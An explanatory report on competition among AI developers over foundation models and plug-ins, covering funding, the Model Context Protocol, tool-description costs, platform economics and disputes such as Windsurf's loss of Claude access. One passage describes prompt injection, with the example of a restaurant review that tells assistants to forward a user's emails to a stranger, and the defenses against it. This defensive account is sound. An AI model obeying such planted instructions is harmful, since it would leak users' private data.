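# Competition among AI developers over foundation models and plug-ins, and the uncertainty about where it leads

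## Foundation models, plug-ins and the companies that compete

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) compete to build the most capable general-purpose models and to get other companies' software and services to connect to them. A small group of American and Chinese firms leads in both. Their competition has brought users better models at lower prices, but it has also raised the worry that developers in a hurry to release a model will spend less time checking whether it is safe.

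### Basic terms

Researchers at Stanford University coined the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). It means any model that is trained on "broad data" and can be adapted to "a wide range of downstream tasks". For example, the model behind OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, can draft a complaint to a landlord or explain a tax form, though OpenAI didn't build it specifically for either task.

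It is not always clear which models count as foundation models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper on how governments might oversee the most capable models, proposes counting data as broad if it covers many economically or strategically useful tasks. A huge collection of web pages would count, but a collection of weather records would not. A model that only generates music likewise has too narrow a range of uses. The paper finds none of the available definitions fully satisfying for use in law, but the main models of the companies discussed here all clearly qualify.

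A model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 175 billion of them. Training sets these numbers. In its first and largest stage, the model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, such as "the cat sat on the". Software compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more likely, then repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. This is called self-supervision because the text itself contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it. The developer then adapts the model, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples), until it answers questions and follows instructions. The parameters don't change when someone later uses the model, for example to get a recipe for what is left in the fridge.

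Training and using a model both require compute, meaning chips and the processing they do. The chips are mostly similar to the graphics processors used for home video games, but a developer runs many thousands of them together in a data center. Analysts often measure a data center by the electrical power it needs, though this is a rough measure because some of the electricity goes to cooling. According to the OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, one megawatt of continuous power is roughly what 800 American homes use.

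Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word. Developers charge other businesses by the token. If a developer charges $3 per million tokens sent to the model and $15 per million tokens it writes, summarizing a 1,500-word article in 75 words uses about 2,000 tokens of input and 100 of output, and costs about three quarters of a cent.

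The OECD estimates that the price of using language models, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. Bills did not necessarily fall, because agents are doing more and more of the work. Agents are models that carry out a task over many steps, checking results and using other software as they go, and they use far more tokens than chatbots do. If prices fall by 80 percent but a job needs ten times as many tokens, the job costs twice as much as before.

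Developers also differ in whether they give the weights away. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. A law office could install one on its own server, so that its clients' files never leave the building. With a closed model the developer keeps the weights, and customers send their requests to computers that the developer or a partner controls. (Open weights are less than open source in the full sense, since many developers who publish the weights keep the training data to themselves.)

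A plug-in is an add-on that gives a model access to outside data, actions or instructions. For example, a chatbot with a calendar plug-in can look up a user's free evenings, suggest one for dinner with a friend and enter the appointment. Without the plug-in, it could suggest an evening only if the user typed in the dates.

### Two contests, and what makes one of them a race

Building the strongest model depends largely on compute, research skill and data. A developer has to pay the large cost of training before the model has any customers. Competitors with enough money and talent can still catch up, and have done so repeatedly. The OECD tracks the "AI economic frontier", the best performance a buyer can get at each price. Over three years, the number of developers with a model on that frontier rose from two to eight, and a place on it typically lasted only a few months.

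AI companies can also compete to be the platform that other services connect to, much as phone makers do with app stores. People choose a phone partly for its apps, and software firms write apps for the phones people already own, so a leading phone can extend its lead even when a rival's is technically better. Similarly, when a bank or an airline connects its systems to one company's assistant, customers have a reason to use that assistant, and each new customer gives the next bank a reason to connect. The OECD lists these network effects among the risks for AI applications, along with the difficulty or expense of switching products and deals that make one product the default, all of which economists know from earlier digital markets. It is unclear how strong network effects are for plug-ins, since a service can often connect to several assistants at once.

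A better model makes better use of the same plug-in, and an assistant with many plug-ins earns money that can pay for training models. A company can still do well with models and badly with plug-ins, or the reverse.

People call the first contest a race, a narrower term than "competition". Ordinary competitors also watch each other, but a bakery that takes a week to match a rival's lower prices loses only about a week of sales. In a race, the order of arrival itself matters, so each developer's speed depends on what it expects the others to do. Suppose two developers each have a new model nearly ready and would like two more months to test it for dangerous behavior. Each might wait if it were sure the other would, but if each expects the other to release now, both release without the extra testing. A false rumor about a rival's progress can speed a developer up as much as a true report. A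 badly tested model can also harm people who neither work for the companies nor buy from them, so the public has less reason to welcome a race than a bakery's customers have to welcome competition.

How hard developers race depends on how much they gain by coming first. If every lead disappears within months, as the OECD's figures suggest, a developer loses little by waiting. But those figures cover only the quality and price of models on sale, and a lead could still matter in other ways. The OECD notes that a leader learns from its users' data, that customers get used to its product, and that models may begin to improve their own successors. The last possibility worries people most because a small lead could then grow instead of shrinking. Developers who believe in it have reason to hurry whether or not it is true.

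### The developers and their money

As of December 2026, the best-known developers can be grouped by who funds them. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI and have grown on investors' money. OpenAI secured $110 billion in February, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank, according to its *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). The deal valued the company at $730 billion before the investment. OpenAI raised a further $11 billion in November, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026).

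Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. It raised $65 billion in a single private round before going public, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts Backers in Focus as Key Terms Remain Open* (2026). Its Nasdaq listing in November raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

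Other developers can draw on an older business. Google pays for its Gemini models largely from the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet, which earns most of it from advertising. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also gets its income mainly from advertising. The Chinese company Alibaba supports its Qwen models from its online retail and cloud businesses.

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, is a newer arrival. Early in 2026 it merged with xAI, Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models. Moon (2026) reported in July, in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, that xAI had been renamed. SpaceX raised $75 billion by listing its shares in June, and it has income from Starlink, its satellite internet service, and from renting out computing capacity. Its capital spending in the third quarter was $19.6 billion, more than its revenue of $14.6 billion, according to Gerut (2026)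 in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*.

High-Flyer, the hedge fund of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, long funded the Hangzhou company without outside investors. DeepSeek first took outside investment in June 2026, in a round of more than $7 billion. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) names the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL as the top backers, alongside Liang, who put in enough to keep control. *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (Yicai Global, 2026) describes company records from November that list the state-owned telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom among the investors in DeepSeek's Series B round. Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, relies on venture capital, and Alibaba is one of its backers.

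Some of these companies also supply their competitors or own stakes in them. Google competes with Anthropic but has an agreement to supply it with computing capacity. SpaceX leases capacity to both, according to Gerut. Alibaba owns part of a start-up whose models compete with its own. Such ties give a supplier some reason to want its rival to prosper, but also some power over that rival. The OECD warns that firms that own both cloud services and models can favor their own products.

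### From ChatGPT to the end of 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. In the first months of 2023 it released a stronger model, GPT-4, and the first ChatGPT plugins, while Anthropic released Claude and Google released Bard, a chatbot it later renamed Gemini. Meta instead let outsiders download the weights of its Llama models. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and two months later Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. DeepSeek surprised many American observers in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight reasoning model that came close to o1. Since then developers have focused largely on agents, especially for writing software. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in January 2024 and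 47 in April 2026, while the number of active language models rose from 22 to 453.

That growth could lead to different outcomes. Most of the 47 may be followers that rely on techniques a few leaders pay to discover, or the leaders may be unable to keep control of what they discover. Judging between these possibilities requires knowing how each contest works in practice, from how a plug-in passes a request to an outside service to how a developer decides that a model is ready. It also matters whether competition makes developers less careful, as the example of the two months of testing assumes, and whether anyone has found a way to slow down without falling behind. Another question is how much anyone can predict about the next generation of models, or about how many companies will still be building them.

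## How a plug-in connects a model to outside services

A language model can only produce text. It can write "Your table is booked", but writing that doesn't reserve a table. *ChatGPT plugins*, OpenAI's announcement of its first plug-ins, explains that a model can write down what should be done, but that a separate process has to carry it out. A plug-in provides that process and the information the model needs to write instructions the process can follow.

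### One booking from start to finish

Suppose Maria asks her assistant for a table for four at an Italian restaurant this Friday at seven. A reservation service has already connected itself to the assistant by describing its functions, which developers call tools. One of its descriptions might look like this (the service is invented, but the layout follows MCP):

```json
{
  "name": "book_table",
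  "description": "Reserve a table. Use find_tables first to see free times.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "restaurant_id": {"type": "string"},
      "date": {"type": "string", "description": "YYYY-MM-DD"},
      "time": {"type": "string", "description": "24-hour clock"},
      "party_size": {"type": "integer"}
    },
    "required": ["restaurant_id", "date", "time", "party_size"]
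  }
}
```

The first two lines give the tool's name and purpose. The rest is a form with four blanks and the type of answer that belongs in each. The model doesn't need information about how the service stores its reservations.

The assistant's software places this description in the model's context, which is all the text the model uses to write its next words. The context also holds Maria's request, the earlier conversation and the developer's instructions. Nobody has to retrain the model for a new reservation service, because it learned to write tool calls in training and gets the details of this particular tool from the description.

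The model first calls find_tables to see what is free. Then it fills in the form:

```json
{
  "name": "book_table",
  "arguments": {
    "restaurant_id": "r_2208",
    "date": "2026-12-11",
    "time": "19:00",
    "party_size": 4
  }
}
```

The model has turned "Friday" into a date and "seven" into 19:00, but the call is still only text. The assistant's software recognizes the call, checks that each blank holds the right type of value, and asks Maria whether to go ahead. If she agrees, the software sends the request to the service with proof that it is acting for her account, so the model doesn't need her password.

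The service makes the reservation and returns a short result, such as a confirmation number. The software adds the result to the context and runs the model again, so the model can now truthfully write that the table is booked.

If somebody else has just taken the table, the service returns an error instead. The Model Context Protocol specification distinguishes errors in how the request is structured, which a model can rarely fix, from errors the model can act on, such as a date in the wrong format. Assistants should pass errors of the second kind back to the model so it can correct the call and try again.

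Trying again could leave Maria with two tables, because the service might have booked the first one and then lost its connection before replying. The developer rules in OpenAI's *Plugins* say that a tool should be safe to repeat where possible, and that otherwise its developer must make clear that repeating it may repeat the effect. OpenAI's help page *Plugins in ChatGPT* advises people who trade through the plug-in of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase to check their account before retrying a trade whose outcome is unclear, because a chat response alone doesn't confirm that the trade went through.

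The first version of MCP, Model Context Protocol (2024), dated November 5 of that year, already recommended that a person be able to stop any call. This is only a recommendation, and each assistant's developer decides what the approval step looks like. In the restaurant search that OpenAI added to ChatGPT on August 10, 2026, ChatGPT shows free times from OpenTable, Resy and Yelp, and the user makes the booking by selecting one, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

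### From manifest files to a shared protocol

OpenTable was among the twelve companies that built the first plugins for ChatGPT. OpenAI launched them on March 23, 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI debuts new plugin feature for ChatGPT* (2023). To build a plugin, a company needed an API, an interface through which programs send each other requests. Many companies already had one. The company then wrote two files. One described the API in OpenAPI, an existing format for listing the requests an API accepts. The other, the manifest, linked to that description and gave the plugin's name and purpose twice, once for people and once for the model.

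Users chose their plugins at the start of a chat, and ChatGPT placed the documentation for those plugins in the model's context. According to user instructions from the MIT Sloan business school, a session could include at most three plugins, and ChatGPT might not use one even when the user had switched it on.

OpenAI soon replaced plugins with custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that anyone could set up for a particular purpose without writing code. The maker of a GPT could add "actions", which reached outside services through the same kind of OpenAPI description that plugins used. The connection changed little, but it was now part of a chatbot with its own instructions. According to Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins*, OpenAI said GPTs had "full feature parity" with plugins. From March 19, 2024, users could no longer install plugins or start new chats with them, and they could continue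 existing chats only until April 9, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on OpenAI's community forum.

Both products were part of ChatGPT. A reservation service that also wanted to reach Claude users could reuse its API, but it had to build a second connection for Claude. With 5 assistants and 40 services, that could mean 200 connections. If they all follow one standard, each assistant and each service implements it once, for a total of 45 implementations.

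MCP, which Anthropic published in November 2024, is such a standard. In the terms of Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, Maria's assistant is a host, and the reservation service runs a server, a program that offers tools. Inside the host, a component called a client manages the connection to that server. If Maria also connects her calendar, the host starts a second client. The client sends a "tools/list" request to get descriptions of the server's tools and a "tools/call" request to use one. A server can also offer resources (data to read, such as a menu) and prompts (reusable templates for requests to a model).

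The server sends the descriptions on request, so they can depend on who is asking. A restaurant manager who logs in might get a tool for changing the opening hours, while Maria gets only the tools for diners.

In the original design, the client and server began by exchanging opening messages, and later requests could rely on what the server had stored from that exchange. The version of July 28, 2026 dropped this design. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), every request now includes the information the server needs to answer it, so a busy service can pass a request to any of its machines. If a service has to keep information between calls, it returns a label for that information. For example, it might hold the seven o'clock table for ten minutes under the label "hold_31", which the model then includes in its booking call.

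The same version gave tools a simpler way to pause and request input from the user. If the restaurant wants a $40 deposit, the server returns a request for more input. The client shows Maria the question and repeats the original call with her answer attached. The database company Supabase wants to use this to confirm the price of a new project before creating it, or to ask the user before running a query that would delete data.

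Anthropic announced support for the new version of MCP in its own products the same day, in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). OpenAI also uses MCP, including for the apps it launched in ChatGPT on October 6, 2025. A reservation service can therefore run one server for both Claude and ChatGPT.

### What a ChatGPT plugin contains in 2026

Apps added visual content to the chat. A user could ask about homes for sale and see a map from the property site Zillow, or ask Spotify for a party playlist. The first time someone used an app, ChatGPT asked them to connect it and explained what data the app might receive, according to OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025). *ChatGPT transforms into a platform with new directory* (2025) reported that an app directory followed in December 2025. OpenAI replaced that directory with the Plugin Directory on July 9, 2026.

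In 2023, a ChatGPT plugin was a connection to a service. OpenAI now calls that connection an app, and has brought back the name "plugin" for a task package that can include skills, connected apps, app templates and interface extensions.

A plugin for arranging office dinners could contain a skill, connected apps, an app template and an extension. The skill would be a page of written instructions, such as "ask about allergies" and "keep the bill under $60 a head." The connected apps would be the reservation service and the company calendar. The app template could prepare a link to the company's expense system, though an administrator would have to configure it before anyone could use it. The extension could show the restaurant's floor plan beside the chat and let the user click on a table.

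Unlike the other parts of a plug-in, a skill is only text that the model reads and, if all goes well, follows. It contains no function for outside software to carry out. Some plug-ins consist entirely of skills and don't connect to any outside service. A good skill can make a model much more useful at a task, but its text alone can't give the model access to Maria's calendar.

The package is a ZIP file. In the format OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* sets out, plugin.json describes the package, mcp.json gives the address of the MCP server, and each skill has a SKILL.md file. A remote server stays on the service's own machines, where other assistants can use it too. The interface may be harder to move between assistants. OpenAI advises developers to build it on a shared standard, MCP Apps, and to use OpenAI's own additions only for what the standard lacks. A checkout button built with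 those additions would need a replacement in another assistant.

OpenAI is phasing out custom GPTs in some workplaces. On October 26, 2026, it stopped letting affected Enterprise customers create new ones. Some owners can move a GPT's instructions and reference files into a plugin.

### The cost of describing tools

Each description takes up space in the context whether or not Maria ever books a table. Suppose her assistant has 47 tools and each description takes 200 tokens. That makes 9,400 tokens before any work begins. At $3 per million tokens they cost just under 3 cents, but the model runs again after each tool call and needs the descriptions every time. Over ten runs they would come to 94,000 tokens and about 28 cents. (Most providers can store the unchanged opening part of a prompt and charge less for rereading it, so the real bill would usually be lower.)

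The assumed 200 tokens would be enough for a simple tool like book_table, but many real tools need more. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from November 2025, describes 58 tools from five services that took about 55,000 tokens, or roughly 950 each. Slack, a workplace chat service, accounted for 21,000 of those tokens with only 11 tools. At 950 tokens each, Maria's 47 tools would take nearly 45,000.

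Current systems reduce this by leaving most descriptions out until the model needs them. The model starts with one tool that searches a catalog of the others. When Maria mentions dinner, it searches for restaurant reservations, and the software loads the few descriptions that match. In Anthropic's example, this cut the context in use at the start from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700.

Tool search also reduced mistakes. On Anthropic's internal tests with large collections of tools, it raised Claude Opus 4's score from 49 to 74 percent and the newer Opus 4.5's from 79.5 to 88.1 percent. Irrelevant tool descriptions apparently distract a model as well as costing money, though the stronger model gained less from removing them.

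Searching adds a step and can miss a tool whose description is vague, so it isn't worth doing for a handful of tools. Model Context Protocol's *Client best practices* suggests switching to search once descriptions fill a set share of the context window, the most text a model can take in at once, and gives 1 to 5 percent as an example. For a window of 200,000 tokens, that is 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, so Maria's 9,400 would be near the top of the range.

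Tool results also take up space in the context. If Maria wants the cheapest restaurant with a free table out of thirty, thirty lists of times and prices might pass through the context. Instead, the model can write a short program that calls the tool thirty times, compares the results and returns only the best match. The program runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage. Anthropic found that this technique lowered average token use on complex research tasks by 37 percent, from 43,588 to 27,297.

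### Where the connection fails

Even strong models often fail when their tools are unreliable. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) tested twelve models under such conditions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 45 percent of the tasks right and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 41 percent. A task counted as right if the model left the service's records in the correct state or if its reply contained the correct answer. Both scores are far below the 88 percent that Opus 4.5 reached in Anthropic's test, but the two tests are too different to show how much of the gap comes from faulty tools. OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 models, which may well do better.

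Anthropic says the most common failures with ordinary tools are choosing the wrong one and filling in the wrong values. It gives the example of two tools named "notification-send-user" and "notification-send-channel". A model that confuses them could send a private message to a whole department. In Anthropic's tests, adding a few sample calls to the tool descriptions raised accuracy on complicated forms from 72 to 90 percent.

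A company might benefit from some mix-ups. A reservation service would like the model to choose its tool over a competitor's, and it writes the description the model reads. OpenAI therefore bans tool names such as "best" and "official", as well as descriptions meant to steer the model away from other plugins.

Sometimes a request is ambiguous. If there are two restaurants named Roma in town, the assistant should ask which one Maria means. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), an evaluation of the unwanted side effects of 11 models' tool use, counts it as a violation if a model changes anything before asking about an ambiguous request. Without this rule, a model that guessed correctly would score as well as one that asked.

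A description can also go out of date. The service might rename "party_size" to "guests", so that calls based on the old description fail. Or it might start charging people who don't turn up. The call would still work, but Maria would be agreeing to a charge she doesn't know about. MCP servers can attach a time limit to their list of tools, five minutes in the project's example, after which an assistant should fetch the list again. They can also notify assistants of changes.

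Instant updates would also let a developer get a harmless tool approved and change it afterwards. To reduce this risk, OpenAI scans the MCP servers of published plugins every day and lets changes through only after automated checks. If a check flags a change, ChatGPT keeps using the approved description, which may be out of date, and OpenAI asks the developer to keep the server compatible with it in the meantime.

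Permissions cause trouble when they are broader than the task. A reservation service needs to know when Maria wants to eat. If it also has full access to her email just to find old confirmations, a single mistake could affect every message she has. Installing a ChatGPT plugin doesn't give it access to her accounts. She has to separately authorize any app that needs her account, and the plugin can access only what that connection allows. OpenAI's rules also limit developers to the minimum information a tool needs and forbid them to ask for the whole conversation "just in case".

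Developers must also label their tools to show whether they only read data or can change and delete it. An assistant can then look up available restaurant tables without asking, but request approval before it cancels a booking. Because a dishonest developer could label a tool that deletes data as read-only, the Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to distrust labels unless they trust the server that sent them.

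Asking the user to approve every call isn't a complete safeguard, because someone who has just approved twenty harmless lookups probably won't read the next request closely. The MCP project lets an assistant ask once for a whole category of calls, such as creating tickets while a particular program runs, as long as the software still checks each call against that permission.

Hostile instructions in returned data, known as prompt injection, are harder to guard against because they can do harm even when Maria has chosen the right tool and granted sensible permissions. Suppose a restaurant review asks AI assistants to forward the user's recent emails to a stranger. Maria may never see the review, but the model reads it in the same context as her request and has no fully reliable way to tell information it should use from instructions it should ignore. Before plugins launched in 2023, OpenAI's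 testers found ways to use them for prompt injection and for sending fraudulent emails. The risk is greatest when one assistant can read strangers' text, open private files and send messages.

Developers train models to resist such instructions and use software to screen what tools return, but neither catches everything. Other defenses limit what a fooled model can do. The web browser that OpenAI offered as a plugin in 2023 could fetch pages but not submit forms, which the company said reduced some of the risks without eliminating them. If a tool sends data out, OpenAI now requires its developer to label it as one that makes changes, so that ChatGPT can ask the user before using it. The MCP project recommends showing users what a call contains before sending it, and treating results from one server as untrusted when passing them to another. With these checks in place, if the review did fool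 the model, Maria would be asked to approve an email to someone she doesn't know.

That protection depends on Maria being there to look. Since September 29, 2026, supported ChatGPT plugins have been able to start a task when something happens in a connected app, such as a new message arriving in a channel. An assistant that works this way while its user is asleep needs tight limits set in advance, because nobody may notice a strange request.

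## How developers compete through plug-ins

Maria's assistant is more useful to her once it can book tables, and the reservation service gets bookings it might otherwise have missed. Economists call such products complements because having one makes the other worth more, as with a printer and ink. The assistant's developer gains too, even though it didn't write or pay for the plug-in, because Maria is more likely to keep her subscription and a business that pays by the token pays for every tool call.

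### How a platform grows, and what its owner controls

A service will build a plug-in for an assistant only if the assistant has enough users to cover the cost. Suppose the plug-in costs $30,000 to build, 5 percent of the assistant's users would book through it, and each of those users brings the service 50 cents in profit. The service then breaks even at 1.2 million users, so it would build the plug-in for an assistant with five million users but not for one with half a million. Some of the smaller assistant's users then leave for the larger one, which makes the smaller one even less attractive to the next service.

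This network effect is indirect because other users help Maria only by attracting services to the platform, and it weakens as more services join. The first reservation service helps her a good deal, but a fifth hardly matters to her, and the companies running the first four would prefer not to compete with it.

The platform's owner decides which plug-ins to list, how to rank them and on what terms they get access. Ranking may matter more in an assistant than in a phone's app store, where people can scroll down to see other options. If the model picks one service to make a booking, the others get nothing. ChatGPT's restaurant search avoids this by showing times from several services. An owner could also charge for a good position or put its own product first. A reservation service that gets most of its bookings through one assistant would have to accept much of this, because it couldn't threaten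 to leave as easily as a service with customers on several assistants.

### Why Anthropic gave its standard away

A developer with its own closed format can make it harder for plug-in makers to support a rival. This helps most if the developer already has the most users. When Anthropic published MCP, an open format, in November 2024, Claude had far fewer users than ChatGPT, so a format that worked only with Claude would have offered plug-in makers a small audience.

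An open standard lowers the cost of connecting a service to another assistant. If a service that already has an MCP server can add an assistant for $3,000 of testing and paperwork, it breaks even at 120,000 users instead of 1.2 million. Small assistants gain the most. OpenAI had more to lose, since companies had been willing to build for ChatGPT alone, but adopting MCP let it use servers that others had already written. Anthropic had little reason to charge for the protocol, because it makes its money when people use Claude.

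Rivals could still worry that Anthropic would later change the MCP standard to suit its own products. On December 9, 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that looks after the core of the Linux operating system. Anthropic founded the fund with OpenAI and the payments company Block, and its backers included Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot already supported MCP by then, so the donation can't explain why they adopted it. It may have done more to reassure companies that were still deciding whether to rely on MCP long term.

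According to the Model Context Protocol Blog, MCP's existing maintainers keep control of its technical direction after the gift, while the foundation's board handles budgets, new members and new projects. David Soria Parra, who co-created the protocol, was still a lead maintainer in November 2026. Competitors can propose changes, but they can't use their board seats to force through a new design. The foundation had 305 member organizations by October, including the Royal Bank of Canada and the Gates Foundation (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

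Use of MCP has grown quickly. When Anthropic gave it away, it had more than 10,000 active public servers, and programmers were downloading its software development kits (SDKs, ready-made code for building clients and servers) over 97 million times a month. By July 2026, monthly downloads were above 400 million according to Anthropic, and close to half a billion according to Model Context Protocol. In November they passed 700 million (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads*). More than 2,500 people have contributed to the project (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026, *Two Years of MCP Builders*).

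Downloads are a poor count of users, though, because a company's systems may download the same kit every time they rebuild a program, perhaps hundreds of times a day, even if nobody uses the program. Tool calls are a closer measure of use. In August 2026, ChatGPT users' MCP calls reached 98 times their January level, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). But January's level was probably low, because ChatGPT's app directory had opened only the month before.

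### What a plug-in maker can take to another assistant

A plug-in maker moving to another assistant can reuse its MCP server and most of its skills, but it should test the skills again because another model may follow them differently. A skill that says "open the side panel" also needs editing if the new assistant has no side panel.

A listing in one assistant's directory doesn't carry over to another's. In December 2025, when there were more than 10,000 public servers, Claude's directory listed just over 75 connectors. Any programmer could build a server that worked with Claude, but very few servers were listed where ordinary users would find them. Faisal puts the number of connectors available for Claude at more than 10,000 a year later, so developers can get listed more easily but have more competitors for users' attention.

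If a platform verifies a plug-in's maker and displays a badge, the badge doesn't transfer to other platforms either. A service that moves to another company's assistant has to pass that company's review and build a new record there.

Users also lose things when they switch assistants. Maria would have to log in to each service again and grant the same permissions. Her old assistant may also have learned that her son is allergic to nuts and that she hates loud restaurants. If the reservation service stores those notes in her account, any assistant that connects to it can use them, but if the old assistant stores them, she may have to repeat them to the new one. Companies that share a standard can therefore still compete hard over who stores the user's history.

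### The Cowork plugins and the fall in software shares

A platform owner can also make plug-ins itself. Anthropic released 11 of them on Friday, January 30, 2026, for Claude Cowork, a tool that lets people who don't program give Claude access to a folder and assign it jobs such as sorting files or drafting reports. One plugin was for legal work. It reviewed contracts, tracked compliance and sorted nondisclosure agreements, according to Goodman, in *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*. ("SaaS" is software that companies rent over the internet.)

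According to *Anthropic's Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic had presented the plugins as a fairly minor update. Investors, however, saw them as a threat. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information and software, lost about 15 percent of its market value. RELX, which owns the legal database LexisNexis, lost 14 percent, and LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, lost nearly 20 percent. Software companies with little to do with law, such as Adobe and Salesforce, fell by 7 to 11 percent.

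Goodman puts the combined loss of Thomson Reuters, the publisher Wolters Kluwer and related legal technology companies at more than $285 billion over five trading days. That total must include many other companies, probably general software and financial data firms, because if the average fall was 15 percent, the companies were worth $1.9 trillion beforehand, many times the value of the legal publishers. Goodman's figure for the whole sector is close to $1 trillion, and Nolan's headline also gives a trillion. The totals differ because they cover different companies and different days. All of them measure falls in market value, which is a company's latest share price multiplied by all its shares, including those not traded that week, so they are not sums that anyone paid out.

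The plugins may have triggered the fall in share prices without causing most of it. On Thursday, February 5, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which could run teams of agents and which the company promoted for financial research. Shares in FactSet, a financial data provider, fell 10 percent. On the same day, OpenAI released a new coding model that it said could also write documents and presentations. Shares in the legal companies Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer had already peaked before July 2025, according to Raymond Blyd, a legal market analyst whom Goodman quotes.

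Investors seem to have worried because a model developer was now offering finished tools for particular professions. Many legal technology companies rent a model, add their own instructions and interface, and sell the result to lawyers. They had assumed that the company renting them the model would not do the same. The plug-ins' technology gave little cause for alarm. Damien Behan, the technology director of the law firm Brodies, described the legal plug-in as a set of prompts that anyone could download and use with any language model, and Cowork itself had come out earlier without alarming the market.

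How much a company has to fear depends on what it adds to the model. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis own large collections of legal material that a set of prompts can't replace. Michael Kennedy, who runs legal technology research at the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, thought investors were betting against the big publishers' growth, not their survival. He was less hopeful about start-ups that charge £10 per user for a contract tool built on generic prompts. The research firm Gartner also doubted that the plug-ins could replace the software companies use to run their main operations.

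Anthropic soon began working with several of the companies whose shares had fallen. On February 24 it announced that Cowork would connect to DocuSign, LegalZoom and Salesforce, and Thomson Reuters' chief executive took part in Anthropic's event. The same day, LexisNexis built Anthropic's legal plugin into its own AI product. A legal database complements Claude, so driving its owner out of business would make Claude less useful to lawyers. Thomson Reuters' shares rose 11 percent on the news and RELX's rose 5.5 percent. These gains didn't make up for the earlier losses, since a share that falls 15 percent and then gains 11 percent is still about 6 percent below where it started.

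Meanwhile, investors in private companies kept putting money into legal AI. Harvey, which makes AI tools for law firms, was in talks to raise money at a valuation of $11 billion, and its competitor Legora was in talks at $5 billion to $6 billion. Legora runs on Claude, and Harvey uses Claude alongside OpenAI's models, so both pay Anthropic, which now competes with them.

### Windsurf, Cursor and the supply of models

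Companies that build on another developer's model can lose access to it as well as sales. Windsurf sells a coding tool that relies heavily on another company's model. This is the reverse of a plug-in, because the outside company owns the product people see and connects it to the model. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf for $3 billion, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf had less than five days' notice, according to The State of AI.

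Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company wanted lasting partnerships and that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also cited a shortage of computing capacity. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had refused Windsurf's offer to pay for all the capacity it needed. Windsurf quickly found other providers for the older Claude models, but not for the new Claude 4, according to *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*. OpenAI's planned purchase, which had led Anthropic to cut Windsurf's access, then fell through.

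Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) criticize the decision as a "kill switch against a downstream competitor" in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington. They compare models to railroads and telephone networks, which governments required to serve all customers on fair terms. Under their proposal, a model developer couldn't cut off a customer for competing with it, give that customer slower service, or use the customer's data to copy the customer's product. They cite an estimate from the investment firm Menlo Ventures that customers paid more than $37 billion for access to models in 2025, triple the year before.

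The proposal would protect a company like Windsurf, but it would be hard to enforce when chips are scarce. Anthropic would still have to decide which customers got less capacity, and a regulator would have to find out whether Windsurf lost capacity because of the shortage or because of OpenAI. Kaplan made that easy by publicly citing OpenAI, but another company might mention only the shortage.

Another difficulty is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of another developer's model. A rival that can buy a model's answers in bulk can distill it, and even a supplier with no wish to harm a competitor might want to prevent this. Ramzanali and Wheeler would forbid only "unjust" discrimination, so much would depend on whether treating a rival differently to prevent distillation counted as unjust.

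By May 2026, SpaceX had signaled that it would probably buy Cursor, the leading independent AI coding company, whose users can choose among models from several developers. Ramzanali and Wheeler, writing that month, expected Cursor to favor SpaceX's Grok models after the purchase. SpaceX completed the deal on August 14 for $60 billion, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026). But the first big change to Cursor's selection of models came from OpenAI.

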